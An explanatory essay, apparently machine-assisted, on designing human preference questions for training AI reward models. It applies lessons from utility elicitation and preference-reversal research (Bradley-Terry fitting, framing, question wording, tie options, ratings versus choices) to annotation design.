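# Designing Human Preference Feedback for AI with the Lessons of Utility Elicitation

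## What utility elicitation and reward modelling have in common

Utility elicitation measures how much a person values different outcomes by asking structured questions. It belongs to decision analysis, which helps people and organisations work through hard choices. Its mathematical basis is a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1947. The theorem shows that if a person's preferences obey a few axioms, a single number, called utility, can represent them, and choosing rationally means maximising its expected value.

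Reward modelling is a much younger practice with a similar aim. A reward model is a neural network that gives any AI response a numerical score. Developers fit it to preference labels, which record which response a person (the annotator) judged better, and then train an AI system to produce responses that score well. This procedure is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* (2026), a lecture from his RLHF course, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert traces the idea of a scalar reward back to the 1947 theorem and argues that essentially none of the theorem's conditions hold for annotators.

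Utility elicitation and reward modelling both turn people's answers into numbers and then act on those numbers. The numbers therefore need to reflect what people value, not how the question was asked.

### The decision analyst's interview

In classic utility elicitation, an analyst questions one decision maker. *Utility Assessment Methods* (Farquhar, 1982) reviews about two dozen methods and divides the work into five steps. First, the analyst structures the problem, chooses a scale for what is at stake and explains the kind of questions to come. They then settle broad properties of the decision maker's preferences, such as whether more is always better. Next, the decision maker compares gambles, and the analyst selects a curve that fits the answers. Finally, they check the result for contradictions. The order varies, and they often repeat a step as the decision maker refines a judgement.

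A typical question sets a sure amount S against a lottery that pays G with probability p and L otherwise. The analyst fixes three of these four quantities, and the decision maker adjusts the fourth until the two options seem equally good. At that point

U(S) = p × U(G) + (1 − p) × U(L).

An analyst can assign 0 dollars a utility of 0 and 100 dollars a utility of 1, because the zero point and unit of a utility scale are arbitrary. If someone finds 40 dollars for certain as good as a coin flip between 100 dollars and nothing, their utility for 40 dollars is 0.5. A few answers like this trace the person's utility curve for money.

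When there is no uncertainty, the analyst can ask about strength of preference instead of using gambles. Morton (2017), in *Multiattribute value elicitation*, gives the example of a hot day on which he slightly prefers iced tea to iced coffee but strongly prefers either to no iced drink. The scores for tea and coffee should be close together, and the score for no iced drink should be well below both. The analyst has to ask because an observer can see which drink he picks but not how strongly he prefers it.

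The checking step matters because people contradict themselves. Farquhar recounts an experiment by the psychologist Amos Tversky in which many people preferred 45 dollars for certain to an even chance of 100 dollars, yet preferred a 1-in-20 chance of 100 dollars to a 1-in-10 chance of 45. If the utility of nothing is 0, the first preference implies that the utility of 45 dollars is more than half that of 100 dollars, and the second implies that it is less than half. Analysts watch for such conflicts during the interview and invite the decision maker to reconsider. People often revise their answers, but most of Tversky's respondents showed only mild embarrassment, and very few wanted to change their choices.

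### From a label to a trained model

In reward modelling, developers put simpler questions to many more people. A language model writes two or more responses to a prompt, such as a request for advice, and an annotator marks the best one. Developers fit a reward model to many such labels, then use reinforcement learning to adjust the language model so that its responses earn higher rewards.

Annotators often indicate how much better one response is, as well as which they prefer. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of Lambert's RLHF textbook, the most common format is a graded scale from "A much better" to "B much better", which developers usually reduce to a binary label for training. The annotators follow detailed written instructions, and a data vendor typically delivers their labels in weekly batches. The standard process has no equivalent of the last step of the analyst's interview, where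 the decision maker sees what her answers imply and may take one back. Annotators also judge on behalf of users they will never meet, whereas the decision maker speaks for herself about a choice she will live with.

Human labels are no longer the only source of reward. Lambert's lecture describes preferences as suited to questions with no right answer, such as which poem is better, which explanation is clearer or which tone is kinder. For a mathematics problem, developers can automatically pair a correct solution with an incorrect one, and a few lines of code can check that a response follows an instruction to use only lower case. Many teams new to RLHF leave out human data and use labels from an AI judge (an AI model acting as annotator) or a ready-made reward model. A rubric is a list of criteria, often weighted, against which a person or an AI judge scores a response. Using one changes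 the form of the question, but somebody still has to choose the criteria and decide how much each counts.

Lambert notes that the balance of human and AI preference data behind leading developers' latest models is not publicly known, and that as of 2026 no open model has been released with both fully open human preference data and an account of how its makers collected it. Human labels are easier to find in evaluation. Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, is a public site where visitors compare answers from two models and vote for one. In 2026 its annualised revenue reached about 100 million dollars, within about eight months of starting to sell comparison tests to companies.

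### The Bradley-Terry model

The step from labels to scores usually rests on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of two responses to the same prompt, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

Turned round, the formula gives the reward lead that a given choice rate implies:

r(A) − r(B) = ln(P / (1 − P)).

If annotators choose A over B 73% of the time, A's lead is ln(0.73/0.27), or about 1.0. An even split gives a lead of 0, and a rate of 88% gives about 2.0.

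Fitting adjusts the scores in small steps. Each label for A raises A's lead and each label for B lowers it, in proportion to how improbable the label was under the current scores. If A's lead is 1.0 and 73 of 100 labels are for A, each of those 73 raises the lead with a strength of 0.27, and each of the other 27 lowers it with a strength of 0.73. Both totals are about 19.7, so the lead doesn't change. In practice, a neural network computes the rewards from the text, so it can also score responses that no annotator has seen.

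Only the difference between two rewards is meaningful, because adding 10 to every reward leaves every predicted choice unchanged. This is why a single score is not the probability that a response is correct, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) explains. The size of the difference depends on how consistently people answer. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) adds a parameter for the annotator's commitment, equal to 1 in the ideal case and 0 for someone who labels at random. If that parameter multiplies the difference, an annotator at 0.5 chooses A 73% of the time when A's true reward is 2.0 higher, the same rate as a fully committed annotator when it is 1.0 higher.

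The formula commits its user to a good deal about the person answering. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists four assumptions:

- Preferences are transitive: whoever prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- One number captures everything that matters about a response.
- The probability of a choice depends only on the difference between two such numbers.
- Labels are independent across pairs, with no effect of who did the labelling.

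Any scoring system requires transitive preferences. Morton gives the example of someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to hot chocolate and hot chocolate to tea. No set of scores for the three drinks can match all three preferences. According to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), such cycles arise when different attributes dominate different comparisons.

The Bradley-Terry model requires majority preferences to have no cycles and score differences to add up. If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, each leads the next by a score of 1.0, so A must lead C by 2.0 and beat it 88% of the time. If A beat C only 73% of the time, the preferences would violate the model despite having no cycle. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, tested this property on human votes from Chatbot Arena and found a departure larger than sampling noise, which no set of scores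 can reproduce.

The four formal assumptions rest on a more basic one. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out that the pipeline assumes each annotator has a preference about the responses on the screen and that the task captures it. They accept that this is plausible when one response is clearly better, but doubt it for judgements that depend on values, such as those about harmfulness, political neutrality and emotional support.

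### Do the preferences exist before the question?

Decision researchers ran into the same doubt half a century ago. It concerned procedure invariance, the requirement that equivalent ways of asking reveal the same preference order. In *The Construction of Preference* (1995), the psychologist Paul Slovic compares this to weighing. Choosing between two options is like using a pan balance, which shows directly which of two objects is heavier, while pricing or rating each option is like using a sliding scale, which weighs them one at a time. Both instruments put the objects in the same order, as procedure invariance requires of the two ways of asking.

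Different methods of measuring the same preferences can produce conflicting results. Sarah Lichtenstein and Slovic ran one of the best-known demonstrations at the Four Queens Casino in Las Vegas. One bet gave an 11-in-12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1-in-12 chance of losing 24. The other gave a 2-in-12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10-in-12 chance of losing 5. Both are worth 9 chips on average. Players chose the two bets about equally often, but when they named the lowest price at which they would sell each one, they put a higher price on the bet with the large prize about 88% of the time. Of the players who had chosen the safer bet, 87% put a higher price on the other.

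The economists David Grether and Charles Plott listed thirteen possible objections to this result and designed an experiment to address them, but they still found the reversals. Later work eliminated the reversals in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency, though few annotation tasks resemble these conditions. Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman found that only 10% of the reversals came from intransitive preferences, while the other 90% were failures of procedure invariance. A feedback programme that collects only pairwise choices could therefore pass every test for cycles and still have labels that a different response mode, such as rating, would contradict.

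Slovic concludes that people often have no existing ranking to consult, so they form a constructed preference while answering, from whatever the question brings to mind. This does not rule out decision analysis. Slovic quotes colleagues who want survey designers to act "not as archaeologists" but as architects, who help respondents build a value they can defend. An analyst who has an afternoon with one client can try to do that. It is harder to see who would give the same help to an annotator choosing between two chatbot answers with a row of buttons.

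A non-attitude, by contrast, is an answer from someone who has no preference on the matter. The political scientist Philip Converse described the pattern in 1964, after finding that on several issues, people's answers to the same survey question at different times had little relation to each other. People with no preference answer anyway, to be cooperative or to avoid seeming ignorant. Ghafouri and colleagues apply the distinction to annotation. An annotator who rates a routine greeting very differently on two occasions probably has no view of it. An annotator who wavers over a neutral reply to a contested question may be weighing real considerations, and her answers carry partial information. If she picks A in 75% of contexts, Ghafouri and colleagues regard that as a weak preference that developers can defensibly train on. A non-attitude contains no preference to train on, and a choice that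 shifts with wording or order teaches the model something it should not learn.

### Random error and systematic bias

Bradley-Terry allows for random error in people's answers, but not for systematic bias. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) treats the model's probabilities as representing noisy answers, with the noise mattering most when two rewards are close. More labels reduce the effect of this noise because it goes in both directions. They don't remove a bias that goes in one direction, though they allow it to be measured more precisely.

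Suppose annotators would, on reflection, find responses A and B equally good. A uses bullet points, and the screen layout makes bullet points slightly more attractive, which adds 5 percentage points to the share choosing A. With 100 independent labels, the standard error of that share is 5 points, so a result of 55% could easily be chance. With 10,000 labels, the standard error is half a point, so 55% is ten standard errors from an even split. The data then strongly support a difference that nobody values, and the reward model scores A 0.2 higher than B.

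Even random error does not vanish entirely. If a fifth of the labels in the earlier example were coin flips, A's share would fall from 73% to about 68%, and its lead from 1.0 to about 0.77, however many labels came in. When the noise is equal for all pairs, the order of the responses survives and only the distances shrink. Xing's analysis deals with noise that is not equal. In his model the log-odds of a choice are

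default + attention × true reward difference,

where the default covers habits such as a liking for familiar formats, and attention measures how much of the real difference the annotator notices. When attention is uniform and the defaults amount to a fixed bonus for each response, Bradley-Terry fits the labels perfectly and the bonus becomes part of the reward. A good fit is thus no evidence of clean labels.

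Attention that varies from pair to pair does more damage. Annotators may split evenly between two responses because the responses are about equally good or because the flaw in one takes effort to find, and the fitted model gives the two nearly equal scores in either case. Xing constructs an example with three responses in which the majority prefers the better response in every pair, but the fitted model ranks the second-best response first. He also shows that halving attention roughly quadruples the number of labels needed to tell which of two responses is better. Both results are about a theoretical model, and how unevenly real annotators spread their attention would have to be measured separately.

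Asking the same question twice helps to find random error, but it can miss bias. *Estimating Utility Functions in the Presence of Response Error* (1987) describes an experiment on air-pollution policies in which direct assessments stayed quite stable over two weeks. This stability suggests that random error was small, but a question that biased people's answers in the same direction both times would produce the same result.

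### Auditing a procedure choice by choice

Finding this sort of bias requires changing the procedure and checking whether the results change. Hershey, Kunreuther and Schoemaker (1982), in *Sources of Bias in Assessment Procedures for Utility Functions*, did this for the utility interview. They identified five choices that every analyst makes, knowingly or not, and found by experiment that each one affected the results, though none should if expected utility theory is right.

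| The analyst's choice | Options in a utility interview | Nearest counterpart in AI feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Response mode | State a sure amount, a probability, a gain or a loss | Choose, rate or rank |
| Levels | Which probabilities and stakes the lotteries use | Which responses appear together, and how far apart they are in quality |
| Domain | Gains only, losses only, or both | Ask for the more helpful response or the less harmful one |
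| Who takes the risk | Accept a new risk, or pass on one already held | Judge for oneself or for other users (a loose match) |
| Context | Abstract lottery or concrete story | Instructions, examples and screen layout |

The choice of response mode can affect whether people appear risk-averse or risk-seeking. In the certainty-equivalence method, a person names the sure amount that she values as much as a given lottery. In the probability-equivalence method, she names the probability that makes a lottery as valuable to her as a given sure amount. Peter Fishburn and Gary Kochenberger had earlier pooled published utility curves to see how people treat risk above and below a target level. Hershey and colleagues' 1981 working paper, *Sources of Indeterminacy in von Neumann-Morgenstern Utility Functions*, sorted the same curves by method. Below the target, 16 of the 17 certainty-equivalence curves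 were risk-seeking, while 9 of the 11 probability-equivalence curves were risk-averse. A pooled average would have reflected the mix of methods as much as people's attitudes to risk, and Hershey and colleagues warned against such pooling. Their warning applies equally to preference datasets that combine labels from different interfaces.

The comparison has a weakness, since different studies questioned different people. Hershey and Schoemaker, in *Probability Versus Certainty Equivalence Methods in Utility Measurement* (1985), removed it by asking the same subjects linked questions of both kinds, and found serious inconsistencies in all four of their experiments. None of this shows which method is correct. In the 1988 reprint of the five-choice study, bias means a violation of the axioms of expected utility, and two methods can conflict without either giving the true value.

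A fixed correction will not resolve the conflict either. *Bias in Utility Assessments* (1989) found that the direction and size of the bias changed with the probability and the stakes in the gamble, and that showing people an explicit starting number could also change them. Farquhar, drawing on the behavioural research of the time, advised using more than one method on the same person and looking at where the answers differ.

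## Wording the question and instructing the annotator

A feedback designer first has to decide what the annotator should judge. Suppose a tenant tells a chatbot that her landlord is keeping her deposit and she doesn't know what to do. Response A is an accurate summary of the law on deposits. Response B is two sympathetic sentences and a letter she can send the same day.

"Which is better?" leaves the standard to the annotator, who may judge by accuracy, style or how she thinks a chatbot should behave. "Which would you rather receive?" is about her own needs, and if she already knows the law, she may have no use for the summary. "Which is more helpful?" is about the tenant's needs, which the annotator has to guess. The person who wrote the prompt could at least say which response she would rather have, but Lambert mentions a doubt, inspired by the AI researcher John Schulman, about letting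 the same person write prompts and label the answers. Her labels might reward sycophancy, meaning flattery and agreement at the expense of truth.

### One word, several criteria

"Helpful" became a standard criterion along with "honest" and "harmless". The researchers who chose the three words did so partly because they are "simple and memorable", as quoted in *AI Alignment through Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback?* (2024). But "helpful" can mean informative, emotionally supportive or actionable, according to Ghafouri and colleagues. An annotator who reads it as informative will pick the legal summary, and one who reads it either of the other ways will probably pick the letter. A test-retest check won't reveal that they are judging different qualities, because each has a real preference and may give the same answer a month later.

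A question that annotators interpret differently lacks what specialists in psychological testing call measurement invariance, because it does not measure the same thing in everyone who answers. This can greatly affect a reward model. Suppose two pools of annotators have the same values but tend to read "helpful" differently. If 70% of the first pool read it as informative and choose A, while the rest choose B, A's Bradley-Terry score is 0.85 higher than B's. If only 30% of the second pool read it that way, B's score is 0.85 higher than A's.

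Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that personalising the AI system may make sense if annotators value different things, but that the developer should fix the question if annotators have understood it differently. To find out which it is, a designer can ask annotators what they took the word to mean, or test for differential item functioning, which occurs when groups that answer alike on related questions diverge on one.

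Written instructions for annotators narrow the range of ways they might read the question. According to Lambert, the instructions also set out corner cases and priorities. Each rule moves a judgement from the annotators to whoever wrote the instructions, and outsiders have trouble examining that judgement. D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026), who treat RLHF as a form of survey design, read OpenAI's public reports and product documentation from 2017 onwards and found current disclosure insufficient for meaningful evaluation from different value perspectives.

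### Partial return and regret

Lambert calls interface design "more of an art than a science", since few people have studied how small changes affect users. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2026), one of the more direct experiments, tested whether a designer can get people to answer the way the reward-learning formula assumes.

Participants compared short paths, mostly three moves long, that a delivery van took across a grid. The van earns 50 points for reaching its destination and loses 50 for hitting a sheep. An ordinary move costs 1 point, a move onto brick costs 2, and a coin adds 1. There are two common assumptions about how people compare such paths. Under the partial-return model, they look at the points each path has earned:

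partial return = sum of the points earned along the path

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(partial return of A − partial return of B)).

This is the Bradley-Terry formula with a path's total in place of a response's reward. Under the regret model, people look at how far each path falls short of the best possible play. When every move has a certain outcome,

regret = best score from the start − (points earned + best score still available at the end)

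P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(regret of B − regret of A)).

In a simplified grid, every move costs 1 point and reaching the destination earns 50. The van starts five moves away, so the best possible score is 50 − 5 = 45. Path A goes three moves straight towards the destination and earns −3. Path B goes three moves directly away, ends on a coin worth 1 point and earns −2. B's partial return is 1 point higher, so the partial-return model predicts that people will choose B 73% of the time. After path A, the van can still finish with 45, so A's regret is 0. After path B, it is eight moves away and can finish with at most −2 + 42 = 40, a regret of 5. The regret model therefore predicts that people will choose A more than 99% of the time. If people label by regret and the developer fits the partial-return formula, their preference for A will be treated as evidence that A's three moves earned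 more points.

The two models agree whenever both paths start in the same place and run to the end. The distinction therefore hardly matters for single chatbot replies, as Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues acknowledge, but they expect it to matter more for longer tasks. An annotator comparing two half-finished programming jobs could favour the one with more features working or the one with sounder foundations, and she cannot tell which to favour from a question such as "Which is better?"

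### Three ways to steer the answers

The first intervention displayed each path's partial return or regret without telling people to use the number. The second taught people to calculate one of the two quantities and gave them practice comparisons with feedback. The third changed only the question. The control group saw "Which path do you prefer?", the partial return group saw "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", and the regret group saw "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

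Two follow-ups made the task harder. In one, people learned the rule on the van game and then labelled paths in a space game with different point values. In the other, the grid had tunnels that sent the van to a random exit, so a good decision could end badly. This second follow-up added a third rule, change in expected return, which measures how much better or worse off a path left the van, including the effect of luck. The question for this rule was "Which path do you prefer to start with?"

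| Intervention | Target rule | People (control) | Labels matching the rule: control | Labels matching the rule: intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the quantity | Partial return | 39 (42) | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| Showing the quantity | Regret | 43 (42) | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Training | Partial return | 10 (10) | 53.7% | 75.5% |
| Training | Regret | 10 (10) | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Training, then a new game | Partial return | 10 (10) | 60.0% | 86.3% |
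| Training, then a new game | Regret | 10 (10) | 72.9% | 72.6% |
| Rewording | Partial return | 9 (9) | 54.8% | 65.2% |
| Rewording | Regret | 9 (9) | 69.9% | 68.7% |
| Rewording, random tunnels | Change in expected return | 10 (10) | 67.8% | 69.4% |
| Rewording, random tunnels | Regret | 10 (10) | 65.9% | 61.2% |

Showing annotators the quantity had a large effect, but it requires software that already has the true reward, so Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues present it as a proof of concept. Training annotators also worked in the original game. In the new game it worked only for partial return, and the researchers suspect that calculating regret had tired people. Rewording the question moved answers about ten percentage points towards partial return and had no significant effect for regret. With random tunnels, neither wording significantly shifted answers towards its own target, but the one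 meant for change in expected return significantly shifted them towards regret.

The training result is partly due to wording, because the researchers asked the trained groups which path had "the highest score so far", or the regret equivalent, when labelling began, while the control group still saw "Which path do you prefer?" The samples were small, and the significance tests compare individual labels even though each person supplied about 50. The researchers also discarded everyone who failed a comprehension and attention check, which removed 33 of 60 people from the main rewording experiment. In the original training experiment, the check removed 9 of 19 controls but only 1 of 11 people trained on regret, so the remaining groups may have differed in more than their training.

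To test whether the labels led to better rewards, the researchers split each dataset into equal parts, fitted point values to each part and calculated how the van should drive to maximise them. They then measured the share of resulting drivers that got at least 90% of the way from a random driver's score to the best possible score. Showing the quantity generally raised that share. Rewording the question also raised it in the original game, for both rules. Training helped for regret but not for partial return, apparently because the random paths included too few comparisons in which one path finished early. Adding 50 artificial comparisons of that kind improved the results.

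These gains are harder to interpret than the changes in the labels. The researchers judged them by eye from the curves. The learned rewards also improved in three cases where the labels had not moved significantly towards the target rule: regret after rewording, regret after training for the new game, and change in expected return after rewording with random tunnels. Those gains may be noise, or they may come from something other than closer agreement with the rule.

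### Fitting people to the algorithm

In every one of these experiments, the researchers taught participants the point values before asking for any preference, because checking a learned reward against the true one requires knowing the true one. In an earlier version of the paper, from January 2025, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue that rewording is already practical because the method doesn't use the true reward. The interface doesn't use it, but the participants had just learned what a coin and a sheep were worth. The experiments therefore show that wording affects how people apply values they have been given. An annotator who compares two replies to the tenant isn't given point values, and has to decide what matters as well as how to add it up.

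If a developer trains annotators to follow a rule, their labels may record that rule instead of what they would otherwise have preferred. The training experiment gives this objection some support. People taught the partial-return rule followed it in about three-quarters of their labels, but when the researchers asked how often they agreed with it, their average answer was 4.2 on a scale from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed). The average for the regret rule was 6.3.

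Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reply that they leave a person's underlying reward function alone and change only how she expresses it. They add that no formula describes people perfectly, so bringing people's answers closer to the formula reduces the remaining error. The reply is persuasive for the van game, because a person can know what every square is worth and still need to be told whether to report the points so far or the prospects.

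The claim that training leaves an annotator's reward function unchanged is weaker for value judgements. If people construct such preferences while answering, as Slovic argued, they may have no finished reward function beforehand, and the instructions help to create one. Lauren Treiman and colleagues, cited by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, also found that people sometimes override their own judgement when they believe their answers will train an AI system. A designer can reduce the conflict between the instructions and annotators' own judgement by starting from the formula that their answers already match most closely. In the main training experiment, the control group's labels matched regret 68.8% of the time and partial return only 53.7%, so teaching people to follow regret required a smaller change.

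### Framing

Wording can change answers even when its meaning stays the same. In Tversky and Kahneman's classic demonstration of this framing effect, people choose differently when told of a "90% survival rate" than a "10% mortality rate". A feedback designer faces the same problem when choosing between "Which response is safer?" and "Which response is more harmful?" Logically, an annotator who picks A for the first question should pick B for the second, but the first draws attention to precautions and the second to dangers. The designer could measure how much the wording matters by giving each version to a random half of the annotators, with the same response pairs. Even if the two halves agree, annotators may still interpret "safe" differently.

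### Ties and opt-outs

If a form has only two buttons, an annotator has to choose one even if they find the legal summary and the letter equally useful, or cannot tell whether the summary is correct. Survey research suggests that there may be many such people. Ghafouri and colleagues report that adding an "I don't know" option to a survey shifts the distribution of answers dramatically. For some pairs, a preference would also be odd. Lambert shows two ChatGPT responses with almost the same content that he was asked to compare.

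Annotators can use a "tie" option to avoid the work of finding the flaw in a long answer. The option can also hide slight preferences that a forced choice would pick up, and these are useful when combined across many annotators. Forcing a choice is therefore reasonable when preferences are weak but real. When annotators have no preference, forcing a choice produces random votes or, worse, votes for whichever response came first or had the neater layout.

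Preference studies differ on whether annotators can avoid choosing a side. Arena offers a tie, as does the five-point version of the usual graded scale. Some early RLHF work used an eight-point scale, which has no midpoint. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues offered "can't tell" and excluded those answers from the data. In their main training experiment, the control group used it for 27 of 500 comparisons, and the groups trained on partial return and regret used it for 3 and 9. The option therefore excluded little data, but these participants knew the scoring and had passed a test on it. Annotators facing a contested moral question might use it far more.

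A designer who lets annotators choose neither response should offer "equally good" and "cannot judge" as separate options, because the developer should count them differently. Suppose that of 100 annotators, 40 choose A, 20 choose B and 40 choose neither. If those 40 find the responses equally good, each should count as half a vote for A and half for B, which gives A 60% of the votes and a lead of 0.41. If they cannot judge, the developer should leave them out, which gives A two-thirds of the remaining votes and a lead of 0.69. If a single button covers both answers, the developer cannot tell which figure is right.

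### Rewriting a vague question

The original form reads "Which response is better?" and has two buttons. For the tenant's message and others like it, a designer could replace it with this:

> The person who wrote this message will read only one of these responses. Which one would leave them better able to deal with their problem today? Treat advice that would lead them into a mistake as worse than no advice.
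>
> Response A / Response B / Equally able / I can't judge, because …
>
> Now consider only the tone. Which response treats the person more considerately?
>
> Response A / Response B / Equally considerate / I can't judge, because …

The first sentence specifies whose interests count, so the annotator no longer has to choose between her own taste and the tenant's needs. "Better able to deal with their problem today" replaces "better" with an outcome. This wording deliberately adopts the actionable reading of helpfulness. The developer should record that choice as a value judgement, because someone who thinks tenants ought to understand the law might have chosen another reading. The sentence about mistakes establishes how to rank a confident letter that cites the wrong rule, which annotators would otherwise decide privately.

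Tone gets its own question because annotators who take "helpful" to mean supportive would otherwise consider tone when answering the first question, and nobody could measure how much it affected their answers. Annotators have separate options for having no preference and for being unable to judge, so that indifference isn't confused with ignorance. The developer can use the reason an annotator writes after "because" to decide whether to find a lawyer, clarify the prompt or drop the pair.

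Before launch, the designer should ask a few annotators to explain each question in their own words. The designer should then compare the old and new wordings on the same pairs. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues chose the wordings for their main rewording experiment by voting among themselves, and the one they picked for regret had no significant effect on the labels.

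## Choosing between ratings, choices and rankings

The rewritten form for the tenant's message has annotators choose between two responses. The designer could instead have them rate each response from 1 to 7, or rank several responses. If procedure invariance held, the response mode would affect only cost and convenience. The casino players violated it, but they were setting prices, which annotators rarely do. A designer therefore needs to know what causes the reversals and whether the same causes apply when people judge text.

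### Why a price can contradict a choice

The casino experiment repeated a laboratory finding. In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) had 173 students choose one bet from each of several pairs. In one pair, the safer bet offered a 99% chance of winning 4 dollars and a 1% chance of losing 1 dollar. The long shot offered a 33% chance of winning 16 dollars and a 67% chance of losing 2. Both are worth about 3.95 dollars on average. After an hour of other work, the same students saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price they would sell each for. Of the students, 127 (73%) set a higher price on the long shot in every pair where they had chosen the safer bet.

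Carelessness probably doesn't explain these reversals. When students chose the safer bet, they later put a higher price on the long shot 83% of the time, but when they chose the long shot, they put a higher price on the safer bet only 6% of the time. Those who chose the safer bet rated the strength of that preference at about 3.1 out of 4, whether or not they later reversed it. In a later experiment, 14 students played for real money, made every choice and named every price three times, and heard their earlier answers before the final round. They still reversed their preference 56% of the time after choosing the safer bet and 11% of the time after choosing the long shot.

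Lichtenstein and Slovic explained the reversals by how people arrive at a price. A seller starts from the amount to win and lowers it for the bet's drawbacks, so the prize dominates the price. Someone choosing between bets has no such starting point. In an experiment with 49 pairs of bets, a relatively larger prize led more people to price the long shot higher but did not lead more people to choose it. The possible losses affected choices but had no such effect on prices. This is an example of scale compatibility, in which an attribute counts for more when it is in the same units as the answer.

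The second cause is the prominence effect. Tversky, Sattath and Slovic (1988), in *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice*, found that people give the most important attribute more weight when they choose between options than when they match them by adjusting one until it is as good as the other. *Goal-Based Construction of Preferences* (1999) attributes the difference to the goal of the task. The most important attribute gets more weight when people have to tell options apart than when they have to make them equal.

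The psychologist Christopher Hsee described a third cause in 1996. Some attributes are hard to judge without a comparison, so they count for more in joint evaluation, when people see the options side by side, than in separate evaluation, when they see one at a time. Suppose a response lists six side effects of a drug. An annotator who sees only this response may not know whether six is a lot. The same response looks incomplete next to one that lists eleven. A spelling mistake, by contrast, is easy to notice either way.

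### From prices to ratings

Ratings and choices may not conflict as sharply as prices and choices do. Lichtenstein and Slovic grouped ratings of a bet's attractiveness with choices, because both depended mainly on probabilities. In *Strategy Compatibility, Scale Compatibility, and the Prominence Effect*, Fischer and Hawkins (1993) found that participants favoured the option that was better on the most important attribute most often when choosing, less often when rating, and least often when matching or naming a monetary value. The casino result therefore probably overstates how much feedback would change if a designer switched from choices to ratings. A 7-point quality scale also has no natural unit, so nothing in a chatbot's reply matches it as closely as a prize matches a price.

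Even a modest shift in weights can reverse a close comparison, though. Suppose response A scores 8 on accuracy and 4 on richness of detail, while response B scores 6 and 8. An annotator who is choosing gives accuracy a weight of 0.7 and richness 0.3:

A = 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 4 = 6.8

B = 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 8 = 6.6

When she rates the responses separately, she gives the two attributes equal weight:

A = 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 4 = 6

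B = 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 8 = 7

Evaluators choose A but rate B higher. The order changes when the weight on accuracy crosses two-thirds. This kind of reversal requires a trade-off between the attributes, because if A were better on both, no change in weights could reverse the order. More labels would not resolve the disagreement, because a reward model trained on these choices would score A higher, while one trained on these ratings would score B higher.

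The three causes can also have opposing effects. If accuracy is both the most important attribute and hard to judge from a single response, showing responses side by side should raise its weight for two reasons. But tone can also be hard to notice until a confident reply appears next to a hesitant one, so joint evaluation may also raise the weight of something that ought not to count.

### Ratings and choices in AI feedback

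In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) provided the early demonstration with chatbot responses. They had Alpaca-7B, a small language model, write five responses to each of about 5,200 instructions. An AI judge, GPT-3.5-Turbo, rated single responses from 1 to 7 and separately chose between the two responses in a pair, with "equal" allowed. Human annotators did the same for 500 of the pairs. Bansal and colleagues call the pairwise task ranking, although it involves only two responses at a time. They then turned the ratings into preferences, so that a response rated 5 beats one rated 4, and compared these with the choices.

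The two modes gave different results for 59.4% of pairs with human annotators and 58% with the AI judge. (The paper's introduction swaps these figures.) Most of the differences are not reversals:

| Result for a pair | Human annotators | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| Same result in both modes | 40.6% | 42.0% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% | 8.9% |
| Ratings tied, choice had a winner | 27.5% | 29.7% |
| Ratings had a winner, choice was "equal" | 17.5% | 19.4% |

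The number of ties depends heavily on the procedure. The AI judge rated most responses 5 or 6, so equal ratings were common regardless of which response it would choose in a comparison. Bansal and colleagues also ran each of its choices in both orders and recorded "equal" whenever the winner changed, so many of its ties reflect order effects. The human annotators were instructed to use the "equal" button sparingly. Ties cannot explain all the disagreement between ratings and choices, because even when both produced a winner, the winners differed in 34% of cases for the human annotators and 38% for the AI judge.

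These contradictions may still come from differences between people. Lichtenstein and Slovic's students answered both kinds of question, whereas Bansal and colleagues used 13 annotators for ratings and another 13 for choices. To check agreement among annotators, they compared a fourth annotator's choices with the majority of three others, gave half a point when only one side chose "equal", and found 62.7% agreement. Scored the same way, the human ratings and choices in the table agree 63.1% of the time. Changing both the people and the response mode therefore produced about as much disagreement as changing only the people. The comparison is not exact, because combining three people's answers on each side should reduce noise. The response mode may therefore still have had some effect, but the 59.4% figure does not measure its size.

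The AI judge avoids this problem, since the same model gave both kinds of answer with random sampling turned off. But the rating prompt included an instruction to think step by step before scoring, while the choice prompt required the model to print only its choice. This difference could explain some of the conflict. Other AI judges also gave conflicting answers, including GPT-4, which did so 50% of the time.

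Another test supports Hsee's explanation. Bansal and colleagues compared ratings of two responses shown together with ratings of the same responses shown separately. The implied preferences differed in 58% of 500 comparisons, although both tasks used the same 7-point scale. Seeing the other response may matter more than whether people answer with a number or a choice. However, the tasks weren't repeated, so it is unclear how much of the 58% is noise.

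The study is less clear about which attributes gain weight in which mode. Its abstract reports that human annotators rated denser responses higher but preferred accuracy when choosing, much like the invented weights above. But in the example its main text discusses, the people who chose favoured a response for its density, and those who rated it marked it down. The study has firmer evidence that contradictory pairs are closer in quality. The average gap in human ratings between the two responses was 1.58 points when both modes produced the same winner and 1.28 points when the winners differed.

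A better experiment would have the same people answer in both modes and repeat each task, as the 14 students did. It would also record which response in each pair was more accurate and which was richer. Because the labels "Response 1" and "Response 2" are arbitrary, the published results cannot show whether most reversals go in the same direction. Such an asymmetry was the strongest evidence that the betting reversals were systematic.
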